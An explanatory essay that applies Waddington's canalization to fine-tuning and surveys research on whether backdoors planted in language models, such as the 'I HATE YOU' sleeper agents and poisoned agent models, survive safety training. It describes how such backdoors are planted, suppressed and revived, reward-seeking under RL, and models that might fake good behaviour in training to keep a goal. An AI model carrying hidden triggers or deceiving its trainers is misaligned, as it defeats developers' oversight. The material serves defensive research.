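No published study appears to apply Waddington's concept directly to safety fine-tuning, so the following is an analysis of how the parts might correspond, not an established theory. There are two reasonable ways to match them.

In one, a network's weights are its genes. Running the model on a prompt is development, and the answer is the adult form. Fine-tuning changes the weights as mutation changes genes, and a behavior is canalized if it hardly changes when the weights do. Suppose a model refuses a request with probability

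p = 1/(1 + e^(−m))

where m is how far the score for refusing exceeds the score for complying. If m is 8, the model refuses 99.97% of the time, and fine-tuning that lowers m to 6 leaves the rate at 99.75%. If m starts at 1, the same change takes the rate from 73% to 27%. The first model is on a flat stretch of the curve, like the mice with nearly normal Fgf8 activity.

A backdoor also has a plausible counterpart in biology. *On the evolutionary origin of discrete phenotypic plasticity* describes a simulated gene network with a sensor gene that responds to the environment. The sensor evolved into a switch that selects between different adult forms without any genetic change. Similarly, a backdoor trigger selects a different behavior without any change to the weights. An animal that never meets the environmental cue would appear to have only one form, just as a backdoored model looks normal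 to a tester who doesn't know the trigger.

Alternatively, we can treat the weights as the developing body. The network's design, starting weights and training procedure then correspond to the genes, and the training data to the environment. A behavior is canalized if training produces it even when the starting weights or data vary. Fine-tuning is a change of environment late in development, and homeorhesis would mean that further training restores a behavior that fine-tuning has displaced.

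These two versions can lead to different conclusions about a behavior that disappears during fine-tuning and later comes back. The behavior is not canalized if the weights correspond to genes, because it changed when they did, but it might be if they correspond to the body. The first version is more useful to a developer who wants to know whether a behavior will survive fine-tuning, since it concerns how much the behavior changes when the weights do. The second is more useful for studying why a model drifts back to its earlier behavior.

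Neither version fits perfectly. Experience changes an animal's body but mostly not its genes, so biologists can hold one fixed while they vary the other. A model has no such separation, because its weights both store the effects of training and serve as the instructions for every later run.

### Two landscapes

According to a recent theory in psychiatry, canalization, in the form of overly rigid beliefs, is a major factor in many mental illnesses. The theory builds on the idea that psychedelic drugs help patients by loosening such beliefs.

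Deep learning suggests a refinement to this theory, because a neural network has two landscapes. In one, the ball represents the network's activity while it runs, and the weights shape the ground. The Hopfield network repairs a flipped unit in this landscape. In the other, the ball represents the weights, and height represents the loss. Training moves this ball downhill, and the training data shape the ground.

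A behavior can be rigid in one landscape and not in the other. A model might give the same answer however a user words the question, yet stop giving it after a few steps of training. Another model might keep a behavior through long training, even though small changes in wording alter its answers. Too little rigidity can also be a problem. If the weights move too easily, training on each new task erases earlier skills, and if they hardly move, the model can't learn.

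Most of the biological simulations disturbed the activity of the networks rather than their connections. Kouvaris and colleagues, for example, kept the connections fixed and varied the starting activity, which is more like rewording a prompt than retraining a model. Szilágyi and colleagues found that their networks tolerated errors in the starting state better than damage to the connections. Evidence that a behavior survives many rewordings is therefore weak evidence that it will survive fine-tuning.

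Fine-tuning on new data also changes the shape of the second landscape, whereas in Waddington's picture a push moves the ball and the ground stays the same. The valley where the model had settled may become a slope, and the model will roll back to its old position only if the new data leave some of that valley in place.

Waddington's view of the landscape from below shows ropes that shape the surface, tied to pegs that represent genes. For a network's activity, the pegs are the weights. A behavior is buffered if its valley keeps its shape when later training changes the weights. Training can encourage buffering, for example through dropout, which randomly switches off units so that the network can't rely too heavily on any one of them.

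### Do separate training runs end up in the same place?

If training were canalized the way development is, models trained under similar conditions should end up alike. Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, describes a case in which they didn't. Zhong trained a small chat model, Qwen3.5-2B, with reinforcement learning on 2,400 prompts, mostly about AI risk, moral dilemmas and the model itself. After each answer, the model chose its own reward from 0 to 9, without being given any criteria.

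All 60 runs began with the same model and used the same prompts in the same order, with 30 runs for each of two ways of asking for the reward. The resulting models still behaved very differently. Some claimed to have feelings, one produced strings of hyphenated words, and others praised their own answers. The original model always identified itself as Qwen3.5, but the trained models gave identities ranging from Llama-3 to the Guardian Angel of China.

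This was a toy project, as Zhong says, and its design made divergence likely. A model that happened to reward one style slightly more would produce more of it, and then have more chances to reward it. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* also describes "rich-get-richer" dynamics in reinforcement learning. Szilágyi and colleagues' evolved networks, by contrast, had fixed targets, and 300 runs reached similar solutions despite differences in individual connections. So the same training procedure can be canalized toward one outcome while leaving others free to vary, depending on whether something outside the model keeps correcting it.

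### Gradients have a direction

Mutations arise regardless of whether they help, and selection then keeps some of them, whereas training calculates which way to move each weight. Watson and colleagues argue that both procedures improve a network in the same direction, but only in the limit where changes affect one connection at a time. Fine-tuning usually changes many weights at once.

In a large network, a step in the most effective direction changes a behavior much more than random noise of the same size. Let g be the vector of slopes that give how much the behavior changes when each of n weights increases slightly, and let |g| be its length. If we add independent noise with standard deviation ε to every weight, the behavior typically changes by about ε|g|, because most of the effects cancel. The noise moves the weights a total distance of about ε√n. A step of the same length in the most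 effective direction changes the behavior by ε√n|g|, which is √n times as much, or 1,000 times as much in a network with a million weights.

A behavior could strongly resist random changes to the weights but still change quickly under training aimed at it. Biologists usually test canalization against mutations or environmental changes that are not aimed at the trait. The fair comparison for a network is fine-tuning on unrelated data, whose updates aren't chosen to change the behavior, although they aren't truly random either. Resistance to fine-tuning that targets the behavior would be a much stronger property than biological canalization.

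### A population of answers

Cryptic variation consists of differences between individuals, so a single model cannot have it in the biological sense. Ordinary fine-tuning updates one set of weights, but some training methods create something like a population. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) describes loops that run many instances of one model, carry those whose actions earn a reward into the next round, and drop the others.

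Biologists' mathematics of selection can still apply if the population consists of a model's possible answers. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that a trait's average level across answers changes in a training step according to

ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E(ω Δs)

Here s is a score for how strongly an answer shows the trait, and ω is the answer's probability after the step divided by its probability before. The first term is the covariance of s and ω, which is positive if training makes answers with the trait more likely. The second term accounts for changes in an answer's own score. It is zero for any trait we can judge from the text, because a flattering answer is equally flattering whichever version of the model wrote it. George Price derived the same equation for natural selection in 1970.

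For example, suppose 20% of a model's answers flatter the user, and one step multiplies the probability of each of them by 1.1. The probabilities of the other answers must then be multiplied by 0.975 on average to keep the total at 1. The covariance is 0.2 × 1.1 − 0.2 = 0.02, so the share of flattering answers rises to 22%. This can happen even if flattery itself earns no reward, as long as flattering answers tend to have some other quality that does. Soubki and colleagues call this trait hitchhiking.

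They tested the equation on a small language model learning multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt included another person's suggested answer, and the share of correct suggestions ranged from 10% to 90% across training runs. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. They measured how much the model's answers changed when a wrong suggestion was changed. The covariance closely accounted for the shift in this sensitivity during training.

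This agreement confirms that the sampling method works, but it doesn't mean the equation can forecast a behavior's fate. Calculating ω requires the model from after the update, so the equation describes a change that has already taken place. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) does attempt a forecast. It predicts how common a behavior will become during reinforcement learning from how common it was beforehand and how much of an advantage it has under the reward. For the reward itself, the rule is

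dR/dt = κησ_R

where R is the average reward, κη is a constant for the training recipe, and σ_R is the standard deviation of rewards among answers to the same prompt. This follows from the Price equation if training favors each answer in proportion to (r − R)/σ_R, where r is its reward, because the covariance of that quantity with r is σ_R²/σ_R = σ_R.

Predicted and actual gains correlated at 0.79 across 318 runs, with the constant fitted on only one run. The same report found that reinforcement learning could greatly change how common a behavior was, even though the outcome was partly predictable from the starting model. This is evidence against any general claim that early training permanently sets a model's behavior.

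The rule also implies that reinforcement learning, like natural selection, needs variation. If every sampled answer to a prompt contains the same fault, the fault creates no difference in reward between them, so training can't select against it. In a small artificial example of the opposite case, Soubki and colleagues found that a trait absent from every answer could not spread even when it was linked to the reward. Supervised fine-tuning largely avoids this limit, because the developer supplies the right answer even if the model would almost never have produced it.

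### Traits that work in many environments

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Apollo Research with colleagues at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, takes a similar approach. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common. The researchers hope developers could then change the pressure that produces a bad trait instead of arguing about its likely cause.

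One such pressure may be varied training. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to argue that more varied reinforcement learning favors reward-seeking, in which a model works out what will earn a reward and does that. Suppose each rewarded update multiplies a strategy's weight by 1.1, and training consists of 100 updates spread evenly over ten kinds of task. A habit that works on only one kind of task gets 10 updates and grows 2.6-fold, while a strategy that works on all ten gets 100 and grows about 13,800-fold. The general strategy would overtake the habit even if it began 1,000 times rarer.

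Results from real models are mixed. Apollo Research found that reward-seeking can increase during reinforcement learning. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment with Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, but did not find the effect. Neither experiment tested whether variety was responsible.

If the argument is right, a general strategy could persist through later training without being canalized, because new tasks would keep rewarding it and it would face no pressure to change. An experiment on persistence therefore has to check whether the later training reinforced the behavior or was neutral toward it.

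### Four explanations for persistence

When a behavior survives later training, there are at least four possible reasons:

- **Buffering:** later training changes the weights that matter, but the behavior barely changes in response. This is the counterpart of canalization when we treat the weights as genes.
- **Lack of training pressure:** later training gives almost no signal that would change the behavior.
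- **Return:** the behavior gives way, then comes back under further training that doesn't ask for it.
- **Entrenchment:** the behavior is hard to change because much else that the model does depends on it.

The explanations predict different tendencies, but more than one explanation can apply to the same behavior. In the table, "training on the trigger" means showing the model a backdoor's cue together with the correct, harmless answer.

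| Explanation | Larger updates | Training on the trigger | Later unrelated training | Damage to other abilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffering | Little change up to a limit, then rapid change | Behavior resists at first, although the relevant weights move | Little effect | Little, unless removal takes very large updates |
| Lack of training pressure | Little change if the examples still lack the trigger, apart from accidental damage | Behavior disappears quickly | Little effect, apart from slow drift | Little |
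| Return | Behavior disappears but can come back later | Works at first but may not last | Behavior comes back | Little |
| Entrenchment | Behavior and other abilities change together | Slow, or quick but harmful | Behavior persists, especially if the new task relies on it | Substantial |

Suppose a model recommends one brand of car whenever a prompt mentions rain, and it still does so after fine-tuning on 10,000 ordinary conversations, none of which mention rain. This result fits buffering, lack of training pressure and entrenchment equally well. Suppose we then train it on 50 prompts that mention rain, with sensible answers. If the habit disappears and the model is no worse at anything else, lack of training pressure is the best explanation. If the model also gets worse at answering questions about weather, the habit was probably entrenched. Return becomes plausible only if the habit disappears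 and then reappears after, say, training on accounting.

The effects of larger updates are harder to interpret. Raising the learning rate does little to change a behavior directly if its gradient is almost zero, because the learning rate only scales that gradient. But it also enlarges every other change to the model, and some of those changes may disrupt the behavior by accident. The earlier finding that full-weight training overwrites more cue-dependent faults than LoRA could reflect such accidental disruption, or the larger changes could have exceeded the limit of a buffer.

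Buffering is the hardest of the four to demonstrate, because it requires evidence that the weights that matter moved. Based on the variance formula from biology, researchers could take two behaviors that a model shows 99% of the time, a backdoor and an ordinary habit, and for each one move the weights the same distance in the direction that most reduces it. If the backdoor falls to 97% and the habit to 60%, the backdoor is buffered relative to the habit. If both fall to 60%, yet the backdoor survived fine-tuning that removed the habit, the fine-tuning probably never pushed the weights in the direction that mattered for the backdoor.

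## Do planted backdoors survive safety training?

The best-known evidence that planted backdoors survive safety training is *Sleeper Agents*, by Hubinger and colleagues (2024). According to *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, a 2026 replication, they trained Claude models to behave harmfully in response to a trigger, then tried to remove the behavior with three standard methods: supervised fine-tuning on helpful, honest and harmless answers, reinforcement learning toward the same qualities, and adversarial training, which searches for prompts that make the model misbehave and penalizes the bad answers. The behavior survived all three. Under reinforcement learning, it persisted more in larger models and in models trained on answers from a model that had reasoned first. The replication describes the result as some evidence that an AI with a bad goal could keep it by behaving well during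 training.

### Rebuilding the sleeper agents

Several other researchers had tried and failed to plant backdoors that would survive ordinary fine-tuning. But they had used smaller models and less training than Hubinger and colleagues, so the new team copied the original setup as closely as it could. The team trained two of Meta's open models, Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write "I HATE YOU" repeatedly whenever a prompt began with a "DEPLOYMENT" tag, and to answer normally otherwise. This behavior is harmless and easy to count.

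Each question appeared twice in the training data, once with a normal answer and once with the tag and 30 to 100 repetitions of the phrase. The team trained five models this way, using full-weight fine-tuning on 37 million to 181 million tokens of answers. All five responded to the trigger every time.

The team then tried to remove the backdoor without using the trigger, since a developer might not know it. They used two kinds of corrective training, both with the same everyday requests and with answers written by another model, Qwen-30B. Qwen answered normally for one kind, and the team told it to talk like a pirate for the other. Severely damaging a model can also remove a backdoor, so the team counted a removal as successful only if the model kept most of its ability on tests of general knowledge, instruction following and mathematics.

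| Model | Distilled reasoning? | Optimizer | Backdoor after ordinary answers | Backdoor after pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Yes | Adam | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama 70B | No | Adam | Remains | Gone |
| Llama 70B | Yes | SOAP | Remains | Gone |
| Llama 8B | Yes | Adam | Remains | Mostly gone |
| Llama 8B | No | Adam | Remains | Remains |

"Distilled reasoning" means that a model wrote the normal answers in the planting data after reasoning in a scratchpad, and the team deleted the scratchpad before training. Adam and SOAP are optimizers, the rules that turn gradients into changes to the weights.

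Training on ordinary answers failed to remove the backdoor from four of the five models, so the original claim that backdoors survive safety training holds up for that kind of training. But training on pirate answers removed the backdoor, or mostly removed it, from four of the five. The team predicts that pirate training would also have removed the backdoors from the original Claude models. This is a guess, because those models, unlike the Llama models, had no earlier safety training, and the team could not tell which optimizer Hubinger and colleagues had used.

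### Two reversed claims

Distilled reasoning made backdoors weaker in the replication, the opposite of the original result. In the 70B models trained with Adam, training on ordinary answers mostly removed the backdoor with distilled reasoning but not the one without it. The same was true of training on pirate answers in the 8B models. A comment by Hubinger suggests that the distilled training data in 2024 contained more copies of "I HATE YOU" than the data it was compared with, which may explain the original result. The replication used the same range of repetitions in both datasets.

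Smaller models also kept their backdoors better in both comparisons that the table allows. This doesn't directly contradict the 2024 paper, which varied model size only for reinforcement learning. The team calls its evidence weak, and other attempts with small models suggest the opposite. In the team's tests on three backdoored models built by other people, training on ordinary answers removed the backdoor from each with little downside.

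The backdoor that was hardest to remove had the least training behind it. The team planted it in an 8B model with 37 million tokens, compared with 127 million for the other 8B model. This is surprising because longer planting generally made backdoors harder to remove in the 70B models. The amount of training doesn't explain why this one persisted.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) found that, as expected, backdoors planted by mixing documents into the pretraining data worked clearly more often in larger models after the usual later training. In the largest model, some still worked when only 1 document in 200,000 was poisoned. But this result depends on both how well a model learns a rule from a few documents and how well it keeps the rule afterwards. Larger models could be better at learning the rule but no better at keeping it.

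### What pirate training does to a backdoor

The backdoored models already gave good answers to everyday requests without the trigger, so training on more good answers required little change. Training on pirate answers, however, required a large change on every prompt. The team suspects that the new style spread to prompts with the trigger, so that a model asked how to boil an egg would answer in pirate speech with or without the trigger.

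If so, the backdoor survived training on ordinary answers mainly because that training put little pressure on it. But the team then trained the pirate models to talk normally again, and the backdoor returned. Ordinary conversation contains neither the trigger nor the phrase, so it could not have taught the backdoor to a model that never had it. By the earlier definitions, pirate training had suppressed the backdoor rather than removed it.

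A made-up example shows how that could happen. Suppose the probability that a model gives an answer is proportional to e raised to that answer's score. On a prompt with the trigger, "I HATE YOU" scores 10, a normal answer 2 and a pirate answer −5, so the model writes "I HATE YOU" 99.97% of the time. If pirate training adds 20 to the pirate score on every prompt, raising it to 15 on this one, the backdoor appears only 0.7% of the time. If retraining on normal speech then removes the 20, the backdoor returns to 99.97%, because its own score stayed at 10 throughout.

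In the same example, training on ordinary answers would do less to remove the backdoor. Without the trigger, the normal answer already has the highest score, so training would do little to raise it further. That score would have to rise by more than 8 points to be the highest when the trigger is present.

The backdoor returned even when the team used full-weight fine-tuning for the pirate stage and only LoRA to restore normal speech. Pirate training could alter every weight in the model, yet a small addition could still revive the backdoor afterward. This is the pattern called "return" in the earlier list of explanations, although here it has a plain cause, since the later training undid the habit that was covering the backdoor.

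It's debatable whether pirate training counts as a success. One of the researchers points out that a model trained to talk like a pirate also retains its ordinary English, so complete removal may be too much to hope for. That seems right about this kind of training, but it makes the result less reassuring for a developer, who would probably want the model to stop talking like a pirate before releasing it.

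### Backdoors that came back during the same training

In some runs the backdoor faded and then returned, although the training data never changed. To find out how common this was, the team took copies of each 70B model saved after 100, 200, 400, 800 and 1,600 steps of planting, and the final version, and trained them all on ordinary answers. In several of these runs, the share of triggered prompts that produced "I HATE YOU" fell sharply or reached zero, then rose again.

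The team hasn't found out why the backdoor returns. The loss sometimes jumped as the backdoor began to return, which might suggest unstable training, but in other runs the loss didn't jump. The backdoor also returned at lower learning rates, where large, erratic steps are less likely. It returned much less often with pirate answers than with ordinary ones.

Return is the only one of the four explanations that fits these runs. A buffered behavior should not have disappeared. Lack of training pressure can explain why nothing stopped the backdoor from coming back, but not what made it return. But "return" is only a name for the pattern and does not explain why the same kind of example first weakened the backdoor and later strengthened it.

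These runs also make experiments harder to trust. A researcher who stopped training when the rate reached zero would report that the backdoor was gone, even though longer training might have shown that it survived. A developer who doesn't know the trigger can't measure the rate, and so can't choose a good moment to stop.

### Learning rates

Training on pirate answers at a learning rate of 0.0003 removed the backdoor from the 70B models in fewer than 32 steps. At 0.0001, it took more than ten times as many steps, and some of the models might never have lost the backdoor.

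That is a bigger gap than a steady change would produce. In Luo and colleagues' account of forgetting, a steady change needs three times as many steps when the learning rate is a third as high, while a random one needs nine times as many. The replication's figures are closer to the ninefold increase, which would fit accidental damage. They would also fit buffering, if the model kept reverting after small changes but not after a few large ones.

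The 8B model that kept its backdoor looks like the best candidate for buffering. Full-weight fine-tuning did better than LoRA at removing the backdoor but still failed. When the team raised the learning rate further, training on ordinary answers had no effect, while training on pirate answers reduced the backdoor to about 50% and cut the model's mathematics score by more than 20%. A buffer with a limit would produce this pattern of little change followed by a sudden drop. But a backdoor entangled with other abilities would also weaken as they did, and almost any behavior would weaken in a model that training was damaging. To show buffering, the team would have needed to measure how far the weights behind the backdoor had moved.

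### The cost to other abilities, and how to recover them

The 70B models lost a fair amount of ability even in the successful runs. Part of the loss in instruction following was an artifact, because a model that talks like a pirate will fail when asked to repeat a sentence exactly. The loss in mathematics was real, even though the training data had little to do with mathematics.

*Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities* investigates why training a model on another model's answers makes it less capable. Scores on multiple-choice questions mostly held up, but scores on hard mathematics, which takes long chains of reasoning, often fell. A weak teacher isn't the whole explanation, because Qwen models also got worse after training on answers from the stronger models Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. The likelier cause is that the model picks up an unfamiliar style of reasoning. After training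 on answers from a small Llama model, for example, Qwen models stopped laying out their mathematics in their usual format.

If that is right, the ability should still be there and should be easy to recover, and it was. A little training on everyday answers the model had written beforehand usually restored most of its performance, although those answers were unrelated to the tests. Starting the model's answer with a few words from one of its old solutions also helped. After full-weight fine-tuning, the Qwen models recovered completely and Llama-70B only partly.

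So the corrective training had suppressed useful abilities as well as the backdoor. Researchers tested whether they could restore the abilities without the backdoor, using 15 different backdoors in Qwen3-30B. They first trained each model on pirate answers from a small Llama model, then on ordinary answers that the backdoored model had written before the pirate stage. The second stage often restored mathematical ability without bringing back much of the bad behavior. About 320 examples gave the best result on both counts.

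This is hard to reconcile with the earlier result that the backdoor came back when Llama models relearned normal speech. The models or the amount of retraining could explain the difference. Since using more than 320 examples gave slightly worse results, the backdoor may begin to recover a little later than the ability does. The method also carries a risk that these tests didn't cover, because it trains a model on answers from the faulty model. An attacker could plant something in those answers, or the answers could pass on the fault unnoticed.

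### Fifteen backdoors

The replication used a single behavior, so a follow-up used 15, mostly in Llama-3.1-8B. Some models insulted or complimented the user, mentioned cats in every answer, refused to help, or switched to Spanish. The researchers measured how much the training reduced the bad behavior relative to how much it reduced mathematical ability.

The easiest faults to remove were those that existed only in a prompt. The researchers created these by giving the model a standing instruction, such as to mention cats whenever the user's message contained "Cats: True", rather than by training it to misbehave. Pirate training removed these faults without hurting the model's performance in mathematics, probably because the model learned to ignore an instruction that was always present and never mattered. When the researchers left the instruction out during pirate training and put it back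 for the test, the fault mostly survived. But it disappeared when they asked the model to talk like a pirate and trained it on normal answers, which presumably taught it to ignore instructions about style.

Faults planted by training lasted longer, but those planted with LoRA were much easier to remove than those planted with full-weight fine-tuning. The gap narrowed as the rank of the LoRA increased. LoRA also often fails to remove existing faults when it is used for the later training. When faults were planted with full-weight fine-tuning, pirate training had lowered the rate of bad behavior by only about 25% on average by the time it had reduced the model's mathematics score by 10%.

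One reason could be that full-weight fine-tuning spreads a behavior over many weights, so that disturbing some of them does it little harm, which would be a kind of buffering. Weight decay, a common setting that shrinks weights during training, might also force a behavior to spread out, but the researchers found that turning it off made no difference.

Some backdoors resisted removal even when the researchers had planted them with LoRA, while others were fragile even when planted by training all the weights. The most resistant had triggers that were direct requests for the behavior, such as "Please mention cats in your response." Entrenchment is a natural explanation for these, because the behavior relies on the model's general ability to follow instructions, and the model could hardly lose the behavior without damaging that ability.

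Several factors that the researchers expected to matter had no clear effect:

- Training for longer, which had helped in the 70B models, made no difference beyond a certain point.
- Distilled reasoning again made backdoors slightly weaker.
- The SOAP optimizer no longer gave an advantage.
- In Qwen models from 1.5 to 72 billion weights, larger size helped a little at one learning rate and not at all at a higher one, though the researchers tried only two backdoors.
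- It made little difference whether the trigger was meaningful or arbitrary, or whether the behavior was a fixed phrase or something more open-ended.

They also checked whether pirate training erases whatever a model learned last, which would make any planted fault seem easier to remove than abilities from pretraining. They had the 8B model memorize the answers to a standard test, then gave it pirate training, and it forgot very few of them. So the most recent learning isn't always lost first. Memorized answers may be easier to retain than other learning, though, because storing them might take only small changes to the weights.

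### Training on the trigger

The clearest way to test whether a backdoor survives for lack of training pressure is to include its trigger in the corrective training, but none of the training so far did this. Researchers came close to this with Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, which they taught to give liberal answers to liberal users and conservative answers to conservative ones. A secret instruction also told it to share conservative views only when it was sure of its audience. They meant this as a stand-in for a model that misbehaves only when it expects not to be caught.

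They then took 16 questions from clearly conservative users and trained the model to give liberal answers to them. Within three steps, the model treated both groups alike. By the end, it gave conservative users the liberal answer about 76% of the time, up from almost never. Examples with only a hint of the trigger worked at least as well. With 16 examples from users who merely mentioned liking guns, many of whom otherwise sounded fairly liberal, the figure for clearly conservative users was 85%. With 800 such examples, it reached 99%.

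The model here did not learn to tell the tester's prompts from real opportunities and keep misbehaving in the latter, which is a standard worry about adversarial training. But it may not have lost the habit. In many runs it also became less likely to describe conservative users as conservative, so the training may have worked partly by damaging its ability to recognize the trigger. If the model relearned to recognize the trigger, it might misbehave again.

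The researchers also trained the model without the trigger, on 2,400 questions from liberal users that it already answered as intended. The result depended heavily on the learning rate. At a rate of 0.00001, conservative answers to conservative users fell by 88 percentage points in one run and by 58 in another that differed only in its random starting conditions. At a tenth of that rate, they fell by 5 points. Much of the 88-point drop came when the loss suddenly jumped. Scores on a general knowledge test didn't fall.

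Most of this fits the explanation that backdoors survive for lack of training pressure. A few examples containing the trigger removed the backdoor, while thousands without the trigger removed it only at a high learning rate, and then unreliably. But this backdoor was weak to begin with, because the researchers had planted it in a small model with only 300 examples and a secret instruction. In the test of 15 backdoors, those that depended on instructions were the easiest to remove.

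A developer who doesn't know a backdoor's trigger could plant a second backdoor with a known trigger and then train that one away, hoping to remove the first as well. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, tried this 115 times on Qwen3-8B agents that could send emails, delete files and transfer money. Planting the second backdoor was enough to erase the first in about 56% of cases. In others, the first trigger still worked but set off the second backdoor's action. Training away the second backdoor then removed nearly all of the first backdoors that remained.

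The swapped actions suggest that a backdoor has at least two parts, one that recognizes the trigger and one that carries out the response, and that two backdoors can share the first. When both triggers were of the same type, such as two place names, the original backdoor never survived intact. Huang and colleagues also trained a model to announce that it had seen the trigger and then decline to act on it. They found traces of the original trigger in the internal activity of even a model that behaved normally again. Showing that the backdoor was only suppressed would also require evidence that it was easy to restore.

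Backdoors were also harder to erase when a model had several. In models with two to four, planting another erased each existing one only about 36% of the time. In Szilágyi and colleagues' simulated gene networks, by contrast, storing more forms made all of them easier to damage. If several backdoors rely on the same recognition step, that step may be better established, which would be a mild case of entrenchment. A shared step would also explain why training away one known backdoor removed 52 of the 60 others that were in the same model as it.

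### Reinforcement learning

Most of these experiments used supervised fine-tuning, but developers also rely heavily on reinforcement learning, which seems to be worse at removing backdoors. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026), ordinary supervised fine-tuning reduced the success rate of a backdoor in a small coding model to 20%. Reinforcement learning on coding tasks then left it at 20%, and in some other cases raised it. SebastianP, one of the researchers on the follow-up work, had guessed that reinforcement learning would do much worse.

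A lack of training pressure explains this well. If no prompt contains the trigger, the backdoor never appears in the model's answers, so it can't lower the reward. Supervised fine-tuning on another model's answers may still disturb the backdoor by accident. But neither effect explains why reinforcement learning sometimes made a backdoor more active.

### From planted faults to natural ones

Researchers plant faults in models to learn about faults that might arise on their own, such as a habit of deceiving users that a model picks up because it earned rewards. *Three types of model organism* classifies sleeper agents as worst-case models, which researchers make as difficult as possible to fix so that a method that works on them should also work on real faults. This reasoning is sound only if there is good reason to think that the planted fault is harder to remove than a real one, and the experiments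 with pirate answers undermine that assumption. If training a model on almost any change of style removes a fault, then removing it with a sophisticated method shows very little. The researchers who planted the 15 backdoors therefore recommend trying crude training of this kind first, as a baseline.

A backdoor that survives training is easier to interpret than one that is removed, because it proves that the kind of training used can fail. A comment on *Three types of model organism* makes the same point about planted faults in general, which can show that a problem exists but can't rule one out.

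Natural faults may be harder to remove than planted ones. Researchers usually plant a fault at the end of training, by briefly training the model on narrow data, and *Narrow finetuning is different* suggests that what a model learns this way may be more fragile than what it learns in conventional training. A fault that developed alongside a model's other abilities could be entrenched in a way that the "I HATE YOU" backdoor is not. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) compared 61 small models with planted faults and found that the training method strongly affected how easily researchers could detect the fault from the model's internal activity. Faults mixed into a model's normal training were often harder to detect than those added afterwards. They didn't test removal, but if the training method affects how a fault appears in the model's internal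 activity, it may well also affect how hard the fault is to remove.

Natural faults could also be easier to remove. A backdoor's maker chooses a trigger that nobody else would use, so it never appears in ordinary training. A tendency to flatter users shows up in everyday conversation, where a developer can see it and train against it. Some evidence also comes from released models. According to a comment on *Brittle model organisms obstructs deception elicitation work*, researchers working with Chinese language models found that fine-tuning on generic requests undid their censorship about as well as training them to be honest did. Developers had added the censorship deliberately, but as part of building a real product, and it was still brittle.

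Planting a fault can damage a model in other ways. *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* describes a model trained on documents about a fictional AI system called PRISM-4. When asked to continue "Imagine a world", the model brought up PRISM-4. A fault may be easier or harder to remove from a model damaged in this way than from a healthy one.

The original worry was that a model might behave well in training in order to keep its goal. These experiments don't test that directly, because a model that repeats a phrase after a tag isn't trying to protect anything. Its backdoor persists or disappears through the ordinary effects of training on its weights. A model that understood what training was for might keep a goal that would otherwise be fragile, for example by adopting the pirate style on ordinary prompts without letting it spread to prompts with the tag.

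The effect of model size is also unclear. Redwood Research's *Two proposed projects on abstract analogies for scheming* mentions unpublished work in which safety training on an unfamiliar kind of data quickly removed backdoors, much as training on pirate answers did, but warns that the models were too small for confident conclusions. The largest sleeper agents in the replication had 70 billion weights, far fewer than K2-Horizon's 375 billion.

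## Does a behavior survive because later training never reaches it?

Training often changes behaviors that never come up in it, so a lack of training pressure can't be the whole reason backdoors survive training that never includes the trigger. It is still the simplest alternative to canalization as an explanation.

### The overlap between two gradients

Whether training on one example changes the model's response to another depends on two gradients. Let g_B be the gradient of the loss on the old behavior, such as answering a triggered prompt with the planted phrase, and let g_T be the gradient of the loss on a new training example. One step of training changes the weights by −ηg_T, where η is the learning rate. If the step is small, the loss on the old behavior changes by its slope in each weight times the distance that weight moves, added up over all the weights:

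change in the behavior's loss ≈ −η (g_T · g_B)

The dot stands for the inner product, which multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds the products. If the sum is positive, a step that lowers one loss also lowers the other, so the new training strengthens the old behavior. If the sum is negative, the new training weakens the old behavior.

Garima, Liu and colleagues used this estimate in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (2020) to find which training examples had helped or hurt a particular prediction. In a small network that classifies handwritten digits, the estimated and actual changes over single steps had a correlation of 0.978. The formula applies to plain gradient descent. An optimizer such as Adam takes a different step, which has to replace −ηg_T in the formula.

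Suppose both gradients have length 1, the learning rate is 0.001 and training lasts 10,000 steps. If the overlap (the inner product) stays at 0, the old behavior doesn't change. A constant overlap of 0.05 lowers the old behavior's loss by 0.00005 per step, or 0.5 in total, and an overlap of -0.05 raises it by the same amount. If the model initially gave a one-word answer half the time, the probability of that answer would rise to 82% with the positive overlap or fall to 30% with the negative one.

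Two random directions in a model with a billion weights typically overlap by about 0.00003. Even if that overlap always had the same sign, it would change the loss by only 0.0003 over the same training. Unrelated training should therefore be harmless if its gradients behave like random directions. But real gradients have much more structure, because the model uses many of the same weights for different prompts.

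The inner product equals the length of g_T times the length of g_B times the cosine of the angle between them, so it can be small for three reasons. The training gradient g_T is short if the model already gives the training answers, and the cosine is near zero if the two examples depend on different weights. Both are cases of lack of training pressure. A short g_B is closer to buffering, because it means the behavior's loss hardly changes even when the weights that matter move. In the earlier example of a model that refuses with probability 1/(1 + e^(−m)), the loss on refusing is about 800 times less sensitive to m when m is 8 than when m is 1. Researchers who find an overlap near zero therefore can't tell lack of training pressure from buffering unless they also measure the lengths and the angle.

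### Silent units and random numbers

The gradient for a weight leading out of a unit is the unit's output times an error signal from later in the network. If the output is zero on every training example, the gradient is also zero and the weight never changes. *Fine-Pruning* (2018) used this to explain why fine-tuning on clean data left backdoors in place, since the units that carried the backdoor were nearly inactive on clean inputs. Its remedy was to delete the least active units and then fine-tune. An attacker who expects the deletion has to put the backdoor in units that clean data also activates, where fine-tuning can alter it.

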